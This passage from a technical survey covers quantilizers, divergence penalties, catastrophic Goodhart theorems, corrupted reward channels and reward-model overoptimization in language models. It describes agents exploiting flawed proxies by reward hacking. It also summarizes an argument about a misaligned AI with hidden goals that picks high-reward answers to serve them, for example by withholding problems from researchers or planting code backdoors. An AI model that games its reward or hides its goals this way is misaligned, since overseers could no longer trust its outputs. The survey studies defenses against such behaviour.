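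The best policy depends on what the agent knows about the error. If the agent knows a limit on the root mean square error, large errors have to be rarer, and the penalty becomes ε√(1 + χ²). The best policy then gives zero probability to actions that score below a cutoff and weights each remaining action by γ(a) times the amount by which its score exceeds the cutoff. If instead the error is at most ε on every action, the penalty is the same for every policy that stays within γ's support, so the agent can maximize the score within that support.

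Diffractor did not know what kind of uncertainty would lead an agent to the tilted policy. One answer follows from a standard identity for KL divergence. Tilting is reasonable if the designer knows a limit on the average of exp(β(U − V)) under γ, which requires large overestimates to be exponentially rare. A designer who knows only the average error has no grounds for assuming such a limit, so a quantilizer is the safer choice.

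### Why keep the top of the distribution?

A quantilizer can still choose the highest-scoring action, which seems odd for a method meant to avoid extremes. In *Why Don't Quantilizers Also Cut Off the Upper End of the Distribution?*, Alex Altair asks why it shouldn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th.

Taylor's guarantee does not depend on where the errors are. If they are equally likely to be anywhere, removing the highest-scoring actions only loses good actions and concentrates probability on the rest. Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles, instead of from the whole top 10%, raises the largest ratio from 10 to about 11 and lowers the score. Always taking the action at the 99th percentile is worse, because its ratio is 1/γ(a), which may be very large.

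However, a designer often has reason to suspect the highest-scoring actions. In the four-action example, removing the exploit raises the largest ratio only from 4.96 to 5.01, and the agent can still average 1.5 by splitting its time evenly between decent and good work.

According to one reply to Altair, cutting can be optimal if the proxy gets worse quickly at high scores. If the designer knew the exact distribution of errors, the agent could calculate the best percentile and always act there, but the best percentile is sometimes quite sensitive to small mistakes about that distribution. According to another reply, cutting is fine for stacking blocks but not for curing cancer, where the agent must do something people rarely do. The useful actions are then in the same thin top slice as the dangerous ones, and the percentile alone cannot separate them.

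### How costly is the base distribution?

The guarantee limits the quantilizer's expected harm to a multiple of γ's, so it offers little protection if γ's expected harm is high. If the exploit does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 for γ, 0.5 for the quantilizer and 61 for the tilted policy. If the exploit does a million units, the quantilizer's expected harm is about 500, which is far less than the tilted policy's 61,000 but may be much more than anyone would accept.

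Commenters on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* disagree about whether a designer could ever know that γ's expected cost is low. One argues that the error bound hides most of the difficulty. A simple distribution over plans doesn't clearly separate the plans that create new optimizers from the rest, so these could make up most of the top slice. Measuring γ's safety by running it many times would also mean trying its most dangerous behaviors. Another commenter has in mind a γ drawn from human behavior in a limited setting, where such plans might rarely appear, though a designer would have only a trained approximation of that γ.

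A quantilizer can also do badly when ordinary actions have extreme consequences. Suppose half of what people do has large unforeseen benefits and the other half has equally large unforeseen harms, so the side effects cancel out on average. The quantilizer's guarantee covers only the harms. If the top tenth of actions by proxy score were all harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose only harmful actions and lose the benefits that had balanced them. MIRI lists this among the method's limitations, along with repeated games, where an agent that quantilizes each move separately can depart from γ much further than q suggests.

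### Carey's conditions

Carey worked out when quantilizing beats the alternatives. In this framework, true performance is U + I, where I is an implicit reward that the designer never wrote down. The designer has demonstrations from people, which serve as γ, and knows that the implicit reward averages at least −k across them. This allows the designer to leave things out of the proxy, as long as the demonstrators mostly get those things right. Three cases have different answers:

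- **The implicit reward has an upper limit c, but no lower limit.** A quantilizer's true performance is at least E_π[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q, and for some q no other policy has a better guarantee.
- **The implicit reward has a lower limit, but no upper limit.** Either maximizing U or imitating the demonstrations has the best guarantee. Anything in between does no better than the better of the two in the worst case.
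- **The implicit reward has no limit in either direction.** Only exact imitation has any guarantee. Every other policy makes some action more common than the demonstrations do and another less common. A huge loss on the first and a huge gain on the second could cancel out in the demonstrations but not in the policy.

The first case seems reasonable for a task where an action can go badly wrong in ways the proxy misses but can't go unexpectedly well. That might describe playing pinball or painting a car. It seems less plausible for an agent that acts freely in the world, since its side effects could be very good or very bad.

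With c = 0, the guarantee also shows how q should depend on k. In the four-action example, the best value of q jumps between a few levels:

| Expected hidden cost under γ, k | Best q | What the quantilizer does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0008 | 0.0001 | Always takes the exploit |
| 0.0008 to 0.10 | 0.1 | Good work, with the exploit 0.1% of the time |
| 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.5 | Mostly decent work, some good work |
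| Above 0.60 | 1 | Imitates γ, with no assurance of a positive result |

Always taking the exploit is correct in the top row. If γ's expected hidden cost is below 0.0008, an action that γ takes once in 10,000 times can have a hidden cost of at most 8. The exploit scores 10, so it is worth at least 2 after subtracting that cost, which is still at least as good as good work.

### Carey's experiments

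Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy that an optimizer could exploit. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being farther to the right. In another, a jointed robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle. The third was a pinball game. Its proxy was the game's score, and the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

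Agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked human demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the highest-scoring fraction.

The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true objective in every environment, but they did not always do better than plain imitation. For the hopping robot, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. For the car and pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Of the three, only pinball met the conditions for Carey's guarantee, so those conditions were a poor predictor of where quantilizing would help.

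The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, but these networks only learned approximations from limited data. The top 1% of the hopping robot's 3,835 demonstrations contained about 38, but the same fraction of the 380 pinball games would be about four. The small samples may explain some of the disappointing results, although Carey did not test the effect of more demonstrations.

### Setting q from evidence

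Jeremy Gillen suggests that a designer could choose q without guessing at hidden costs by measuring how reliable the proxy is on ordinary behavior and calculating q from that. In his proposal, the proxy is a model that predicts a probability distribution over each policy's true value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer tests the model on examples it did not see in training to get an upper limit B on its average prediction loss under γ.

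If we add a constant C to keep that loss from being negative, a policy distribution with a largest ratio of 1/q can increase it by at most a factor of 1/q. The agent considers every true utility function that would keep the loss within (B + C)/q and picks the distribution with the best worst-case value. Optimizing harder raises the predicted value but also allows more ways for the predictions to be wrong, so a more accurate proxy permits more optimization.

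If the designer instead measures the average distance between proxy and true value, the best policy is always a quantilizer, as Taylor had shown earlier. With Gillen's measure, it sometimes isn't. In some toy examples, the best policy also avoided the very top of the distribution because the value estimates there were too noisy.

The amount of testing limits how small q can safely be. Suppose a designer checks 1,000 ordinary actions and finds no serious errors. At the usual 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 might then make serious errors up to 1.5% of the time, and at q = 0.003 the bound reaches about 100%, so the test provides no guarantee. Keeping the same guarantee with a smaller q takes proportionally more testing, and someone has to be able to recognize the errors.

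One commenter replied that almost any method of restraining an optimizer is optimal for some worst-case problem, so the question is which problem designers want to solve. Gillen agreed, but argued that the problem quantilizers solve matches the danger of selecting for the proxy's upward errors and uses a bound designers can measure. Another commenter worried that designers would always be tempted to let the agent optimize slightly harder. Gillen thought a calculated q might be somewhat less tempting to adjust than one chosen by hand.

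### A quantilizer as an optimizer with a few bits

Halving q cuts the set of acceptable actions in half, so log₂(1/q) is a natural measure, in bits, of how hard a quantilizer optimizes. One critic argues that a quantilizer is no better than a perfect optimizer limited to plans that can be described in about that many bits. For q = 1/1,024, the limit is ten bits plus some constant.

The argument works in both directions. Only about 2,000 plans have descriptions of ten bits or fewer. If γ is uniform over those plans, each has a probability of at least about 1/2,000, so a quantilizer with q at that value has to choose the best plan or one that scores equally well. Conversely, a short program can generate a fixed pseudo-random list of plans drawn from γ. About one plan in 1,024 is in the top 1/1,024, so the first few thousand should include one. Its position on the list takes little more than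 ten bits to write down, so an optimizer with that many bits could score as well as the quantilizer. The critic concludes that quantilizers fail, because researchers had already considered limiting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory.

However, this argument compares the two agents' proxy scores, whereas Taylor's guarantee is about costs. An optimizer limited to a few bits could use them on a short program that builds a maximizer. The quantilizer almost never does this if γ describes human behavior and people almost never do it. But if γ is uniform over short programs, the plan isn't rare, and a cap of 1,024 times its base probability may allow the quantilizer to choose it every time.

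## What happens when the performance measure is wrong?

If the performance measure is wrong, an agent may meet the threshold through the measure's errors instead of through good work. Staying close to a trusted base distribution γ helps, but closeness in KL divergence is weak protection if the measure's errors are occasionally very large under γ. In the worst case, a policy can have almost no KL divergence from γ and an extremely high average score, yet be no more useful than γ.

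### Meeting the threshold by gambling

The exploit in the four-action example scored 10. Suppose instead that the proxy has no upper limit, so that for any number M, γ gives some small probability p to actions scoring at least M. Let μ be the average score under γ. An agent can then reach any threshold τ above μ by following γ nearly all the time and taking one of these actions with probability

ε ≈ (τ − μ)/M.

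If the agent needs one more point on average and M is a million, it has to choose an action that scores above M only once in a million choices. If it keeps γ's relative probabilities within that group of actions and within the rest, the formula for two options gives its divergence from γ. When M is large, the divergence is roughly ε ln(ε/p), which is at most (τ − μ) ln(1/p)/M. It therefore goes to zero as M grows if ln(1/p) grows more slowly than M, which means that extreme scores become rare more slowly than exponentially. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

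The table compares a heavy-tailed base distribution (p = 1/M³) with a light-tailed one (p = exp(−M)). In both cases the agent needs about one more point.

| M | How often the agent gambles | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

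With the light tail, gambling on larger scores requires more KL divergence from γ. The smallest divergence that gains the point is 0.31 nats, which comes from tilting the whole distribution moderately. With the heavy tail, no least-KL policy exists, because for any policy that meets τ, another meets it while staying closer to γ by gambling more rarely on a higher score. The formula for the tilted policy also fails, since its normalizing constant Z(β) is infinite for every β above zero.

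A real agent has finitely many actions, so its proxy has a maximum and a least-KL policy exists. But if the maximum is high enough, that policy is still a gamble on an action that scores close to the maximum.

### The catastrophic Goodhart theorems

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze how error in the performance measure affects the true value of the agent's behavior. They write this proxy measure as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error.

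Kwa and colleagues' first theorem generalizes the gamble by showing that, starting from any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, a policy can reach any average with arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their second theorem shows that when the distribution is light-tailed, a small divergence can only move the average a little. Suppose that V is light-tailed but the errors make U heavy-tailed. The two theorems then imply that some policies with almost no divergence have an enormous average U, but an average V at most slightly above its level under γ. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart and show that it can occur in language models, where a policy picks one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

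The first theorem also applies to harm. If γ's harms are heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from γ can have any amount of expected harm. Such a policy seems more worrying than a useless one.

These theorems show that bad policies exist, but training might not find them. When a developer maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, which might allow V to grow too. They are more concerned about training that rewards a bounded function of the average score. Once the average is high enough, the agent can improve only by reducing its divergence, which it can do by gambling on ever larger errors. A performance threshold is such a function, because it treats every average above τ as equally good. In this respect, the least-KL policy above a threshold may be less safe than ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement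 learning.

The theorems for light tails are more encouraging. If the true value V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average of V grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Some of the optimization selects for error, but enough selects for true value to keep raising it.

Independence is a strong assumption, and errors that average zero are not enough without it. In one of their examples, the true value V follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. An action can then score 10 by having a true value ten standard deviations above average, or by having a true value near 1 and an error about 4.5 standard deviations above zero. The second is far more common, so nearly every action that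 passes a very high threshold has a true value below 1.

### The tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous because of an outlier.

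Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence was extremely improbable under the chat model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, at a divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model. With the same divergence, an agent could always choose from roughly the best 1 in 600,000 of the chat model's ordinary responses.

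This is decent evidence that gambling would not have worked against these two models. However, the search may have missed higher-scoring sequences, and a light-tailed score only suggests that the error is light-tailed. Other proxies may be heavy-tailed. Financial returns are, for example, so an agent that trades shares for profit has a heavy-tailed reward even if the reward has no error.

### Corrupted rewards

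One can also limit the number of errors instead of their size. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

If any reward might be wrong, no agent can be confident of doing well. The robot could bake cakes instead, but the reward reading for cakes might be the faulty one. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that only a few states are corrupt, that high true rewards are common among the risky states, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there.

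Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximizes its observed reward can lose nearly all the reward available. So can an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, because it has no way to check which readings are wrong. A quantilizing agent does better by visiting every state, picking one at random from those with an observed reward above a cutoff, and staying there. If at most a fraction c of the states are corrupt and the cutoff is 1 − √c, its average loss per step is at most 1 − (1 − √c)², where 1 is the highest possible reward. With c = 0.1%, this bound is about 0.06.

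Softmax, a common way to randomize in reinforcement learning, is a tilted policy with a uniform base distribution, and it has no such guarantee. Suppose one action leads to a good state with a reward just below 1, and a thousand others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Softmax will almost always end up in the corrupt state, however random it is. The quantilizing agent chooses randomly between the two states, so it picks the good one half the time. Randomizing over high-scoring policies can fail in the same way as softmax, because many different policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state.

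Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward. The maximizer is Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method.

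| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, cutoff 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, cutoff 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, cutoff 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizers did far better when there were several goal tiles. With only one, the quantilizer with the highest cutoff did worse than an agent that stood on an empty tile. Results also varied a lot between runs because they depended so much on the agent's luck in choosing a tile. Everitt and colleagues describe a version for environments where an agent can't stay in one state, but they say it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

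### Overoptimization in language models

Experiments on language models usually show a gradual failure, in which true performance improves for a while and then declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true, or "gold", reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies.

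They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

Both curves peak and then fall. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain falls back to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks. Under the reinforcement learning formula, this happens at about 7.4 times the peak divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gold reward declined more slowly.

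Adding a KL penalty did not improve the curve. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. A performance threshold would probably also act like early stopping. The threshold would help if the designer set τ below the proxy score at which the gold reward peaks, but the designer can't find that point from the proxy score alone, because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold reward starts to fall.

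These declines are somewhat puzzling if reward models have light-tailed errors, since independent light-tailed errors should not make true performance fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, because text whose proxy score is much too high may have features that people dislike. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

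More recent work asks how much divergence a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the proxy comes from C comparisons between responses, and the policy's KL budget is K nats, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

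σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pC)}),

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond about ln(pC) nats, a larger budget cannot raise the bound and may only give the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. Multiplying the data by 500 adds only about 6 nats to the useful budget.

Aouad and colleagues checked this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly as the square root of ln C, under both best-of-n and exponential tilting. For the smallest proxy, ln C fitted almost as well. Under either fit, the returns to more data diminish quickly. They have not extended the theory to other distributions of true reward, so it gives no assurance about rare catastrophes.

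### Correlated proxies

Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), reward hacking occurs when a proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy, but a policy that optimizes the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. But when self-driving cars optimized average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

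In the four-action example, if the exploit, which scores 10 on the proxy, has a true value of −10 and the proxy is right about every other action, the correlation between proxy and true value under γ is 0.96. At τ = 1.5, the tilted policy takes the exploit 6.1% of the time and has an average true value of 0.28, compared with 0.60 for γ. This is reward hacking by the definition above, at a divergence of only 0.45 nats. The quantilizer that meets the same threshold has an average true value of 1.49.

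Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that uses chi-squared divergence instead. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

In the example, this bound guarantees an average true value of at least 1.25 for the policy that meets the threshold with the least chi-squared divergence. It guarantees only 0.27 for the tilted policy, which is almost exactly that policy's actual average. A designer with an estimate of r could maximize the right-hand side without knowing the true reward.

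Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in five environments. In four of them, the penalties in the table compare how often policies reach each combination of state and action. In the fifth, a language model, they compare the distributions of responses. All figures are median true rewards, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
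|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Either penalty was much better than none. Chi-squared did better than KL in every row, but the difference was large only in the tomato-watering grid. KL did better in the pandemic simulation, though, when both penalties compared only the states the policies reached. The comparison favors both penalties because it uses the strength that gave each one the highest true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way, although chi-squared seemed to work over a wider range of strengths than KL.

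*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found a weakness in the chi-squared method in practice. The method uses a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy reaches a state than the base policy does. This ratio should be very large for states the base policy never reaches, which should keep the agent away from them. But the original training gave the network too few updates to learn this, so some policies still reached those states. More training reduced the problem.

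Liu and colleagues also propose training an agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. As expected, agents trained this way did better on worst-case reward than those trained with the chi-squared method, and they remained competitive on the actual true reward.

### Recent tests of KL penalties

Tests from 2026 give little reason to rely on a KL penalty alone. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to score well with a 14-billion-parameter judge, then had a stronger model evaluate the results. Without a penalty, the trained model exploited the judge's mistakes. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 did not prevent similar reward hacking, consistent with what Gao and colleagues found in 2022. The tests covered only one pair of models, and a much heavier penalty would presumably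 have kept the trained model close to its original behavior but made it learn less.

Penalty strength will probably be hard to tune because, according to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the effect of proxy error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. In the four-action example, the exploit scores 8 points more than good work, so each increase of 0.1 in β multiplies the exploit's odds relative to good work by exp(0.8), or about 2.2.

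That paper also gives a theoretical case for combining several reward models so that their errors partly cancel, though errors that all the models share would not. Liu and colleagues included such an ensemble in their language model experiment and found only a limited improvement in true reward over the base policy.

### Capping the proxy

The simplest remedy for a heavy tail is to put a fixed cap on each action's score. A policy then can't keep reducing the entropy it gives up by gambling on ever higher scores, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Capping only the average score would leave gambling as attractive as before.

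How much a cap helps depends on where it is. In the four-action example, honest work scores at most 2. These are the least-KL policies at τ = 1.5 under different caps:

| Cap on each score | Probability of the exploit | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no effect) | 6.1% | 612 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 407 |
| 3 | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2 | 0.06% | 5.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.10% | 10 |

Capping scores at 2 works almost as well as a quantilizer, because the exploit then scores no more than good work. Capping them at 5 barely helps, even though it halves the exploit's score. A cap of 1.5 equals the threshold, so the agent can never take an action that scores less and must always choose between good work and the exploit. With a lower cap, it couldn't meet the threshold.

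The designer therefore needs a fairly good idea of how well honest work can score. This is plausible for painting a car but less so for a research task, where an unusually high score might reflect a real breakthrough. Kwa and colleagues point out that a share-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Developers of Atari-playing agents have long clipped changes in the game score to between −1 and 1, but in those games the score matters less than learning to play.

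### Requiring a high probability of passing

Instead of requiring a high average score, a designer can require that the agent score at least t with probability at least P. Scores above t then bring no advantage, as with the rule that every action must pass. If a fraction A of γ's actions pass, the least-KL policy multiplies the probability of every passing action by P/A. Suppose the agent in the four-action example must do at least decent work 95% of the time. Half of γ's actions pass, so the exploit's probability rises from 0.01% to only 0.019%.

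Errors can still dominate if t is too high. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have a sufficiently heavy tail and are independent of the true value, the average true value of passing actions returns to γ's average as t rises.

Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution under γ, and one action in 1,000, regardless of its true value, has an error so large that the action passes any test.

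| Passing score t | Share of γ's actions that pass | Share of passing actions that are errors | Average true value of passing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 97% | 0.13 |

As the passing score t rises, the average true value of the passing actions rises and then collapses, much like Gao and colleagues' curves but for a simpler reason. Excellent actions become rarer at higher t, while errors stay equally common. A quantilizer that samples from the top 0.1% would fail in the same way. At the best passing score, most passing actions are still scored correctly, and the designer has to examine some of them to find that score.

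### Bounding the largest ratio

Limiting the largest probability ratio rules out gambles that take little KL divergence, without requiring the designer to choose a cap. In the heavy-tailed example, where p = 1/M³, gambling on a score of 1,000 takes 0.013 nats of KL divergence but makes the extreme actions a million times as likely as under γ. A quantilizer achieves the same one-point gain by sampling from the top 22% of γ. This makes no action more than 4.6 times as likely as under γ, and scores above 1,000 occur about five times in a billion choices.

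The three measures of divergence prevent the gamble under different assumptions about the score's tail. Minimizing KL divergence prevents it only if the tail shrinks at least exponentially. Minimizing chi-squared divergence prevents it whenever the score has a finite variance under γ, because raising the average by Δ then requires a chi-squared divergence of at least Δ² divided by that variance. If the variance is infinite, the chi-squared divergence of a gamble can go to zero too. Minimizing the largest ratio prevents the gamble whenever the average score under γ is finite, so it is the safest choice for a designer who knows little about the tail.

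The ratio also affects how well a designer can test the proxy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* studies developers who correct an AI judge with a limited number of expert labels and then optimize against the corrected judge. It proves that the loss from the judge's remaining errors is at most the product of β/2, the variance of those errors, and a maximum probability ratio between the policies that optimization might produce and the distribution that supplied the labeled examples. If the examples come from the base model, this ratio can be very large, because the base model rarely produces the outputs the optimized model will favor.

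The paper therefore draws the examples to label from a distribution that covers all the policies that might result. In a simple model with K kinds of bad output that the judge overrates, labeling the base model's outputs takes on the order of K/ε labels, where ε is the chance that the base model produces any of those kinds. Using the covering distribution takes only about K labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, labeling the base model's outputs left the reward hacking in place, while labeling outputs from the covering distribution reduced it. The method assumes that the true reward is within a known distance of the judge's, which developers usually cannot verify.

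## Why would random choice be safe, and random among which options?

Random choice is safe when harmful options are a small share of the options that meet the threshold. That share depends on the task and on how the designer lists or weights the options. Weighting them by how often people choose them avoids the worst problems. But an agent usually has only a learned imitation of human behavior, and a policy that stays close to the imitation may not stay close to what people actually do.

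### Are harmful options scarce?

The simplest argument for random choice is that harmful plans may be a small fraction of those that meet the threshold. Suppose 1,000 plans meet it and ten of them are harmful. An agent that picks one at random does harm 1% of the time. A maximizer does harm every time if the highest-scoring plan is one of the ten, and an agent with a hidden harmful goal would pick one of the ten deliberately.

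*Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, considers a misaligned AI with hidden goals. When many answers earn the same reward, the AI can choose the ones that serve those goals. For example, it might give sound advice about which experiments to run but never mention problems the researchers have overlooked. An AI that chose randomly among the high-reward answers couldn't do this systematically.

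Randomness works best against harms that need several choices to fit together. If an attack needs a particular flaw in each of five programs, and one in ten acceptable versions of each program has the needed flaw, random choice produces all five flaws only once in 100,000 times.

The post makes only a weak assumption about how rare bad answers are, which is that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar reward. It concludes that random choice gives a good answer at least half the time. One commenter saw no way to strengthen "at least half the time" to "almost always". One reply predicted that nearly all high-reward answers would be good, but another doubted that the post's method could make code backdoors rare enough, since a single one might be catastrophic.

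Heitzig, of the SatisfIA project, thinks unsafe ways of meeting a goal may be too common for random choice to avoid, and therefore prefers explicit safety criteria. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, the algorithm first selects a few candidate actions and then sets their probabilities so that the expected results stay within the required range. The designer can have the algorithm select candidates by a safety criterion instead of at random.

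Heitzig's objection is strong because harmful plans may no longer be rare when the task changes. If a higher threshold leaves only 20 of the 1,000 plans, including all ten harmful ones, a random chooser does harm half the time.

In some tasks, most of the adequate options are harmful. Suppose a machine can give a patient any dose of a painkiller from 1 to 100 milligrams. Doses of at least 5 milligrams relieve the pain, doses above 10 are dangerous, and the proxy measures only pain relief. If the machine picks uniformly at random among the doses that relieve the pain, it gives a dangerous dose about 95% of the time.

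### A minimax argument for entropy

Maximum entropy also has a justification that doesn't rely on harmful options being scarce. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) considers a forecaster who must predict a random outcome x, knowing only that its true distribution belongs to some set, such as all distributions with a certain average. If the forecast gives x a probability of q(x), the loss is −log q(x), which is large when that probability is small. Under general conditions, the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss is the distribution in the set with the most entropy.

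For example, suppose the outcome is 0, 1 or 2 and its average is 1. The maximum-entropy forecast gives each outcome a probability of one third, and its expected loss is 1.58 bits whatever the true distribution is. A forecaster who gives outcome 1 a probability of one half and the others one quarter each loses 1 bit if the outcome is always 1, but 2 bits if it is never 1.

The proof is short when the forecaster knows an average. The logarithm of the maximum-entropy forecast is a linear function of the quantity whose average is known, so the forecast has the same expected loss, equal to its entropy, under every distribution with that average. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if the maximum-entropy distribution is the true one, so its worst case is worse.

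This result is about forecasts and doesn't carry over easily to actions. If x were the right action and q the agent's policy, the logarithmic loss would penalize the agent for rarely trying the right action but would ignore how much damage the other actions do. Grünwald and Dawid show that other kinds of loss have their own versions of entropy, and that maximizing the matching version leads to the minimax decision. If the loss measures harm and one action is always nearly harmless, the minimax decision may be to take that action every time.

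Their analysis also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the distribution of the outcome, which is rarely true of an agent acting in the world. They take no position on whether minimax is a good principle.

### Which wrong rewards does entropy guard against?

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximizes the sum of expected reward and action entropy. They show that this sum equals the policy's lowest expected reward across a certain set of altered reward functions. An agent trained on one reward function therefore has a guaranteed minimum expected reward under every other function in the set.

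The guarantee offers no protection if some actions turn out worse than expected. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that the worst alteration adds −log π(a) to the reward for each action a. With a finite list of actions, this term is never negative, so the worst-case reward for each action is at least as high as the original.

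Brekelmans and colleagues get a more useful guarantee by measuring divergence from a base distribution. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true value of action a. If

Σ γ(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1

in every situation, then for a single choice the policy's average true value is at least

E_π[U] − KL(π‖γ)/β.

The sum equals 1 when the proxy has no errors. The condition therefore allows the proxy to overestimate one action only if it underestimates another in the same situation. Large overestimates count exponentially more than small ones. A smaller β permits larger errors but lowers the guaranteed value.

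In the four-action example, the tilted policy that scores 1.5 has a guaranteed true value of 0.86 when the condition holds. The condition holds, for instance, if every action is really worth 0.86, in which case the proxy overstates the exploit by about 9 points but also understates idling. In the earlier case where the exploit is really worth −10, the sum is about 126, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the true average is 0.28.

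The theorems protect against limited errors in a roughly correct goal. They don't cover every wrong goal, because the agent's favorite actions can be far worse than the proxy indicates while no other actions are better than it indicates.

### Obstacles and moved targets

Eysenbach and Levine also prove that maximum-entropy training protects against some changes in the environment's dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions. To get this guarantee, a designer trains the agent on a "pessimistic" reward,

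(1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a),

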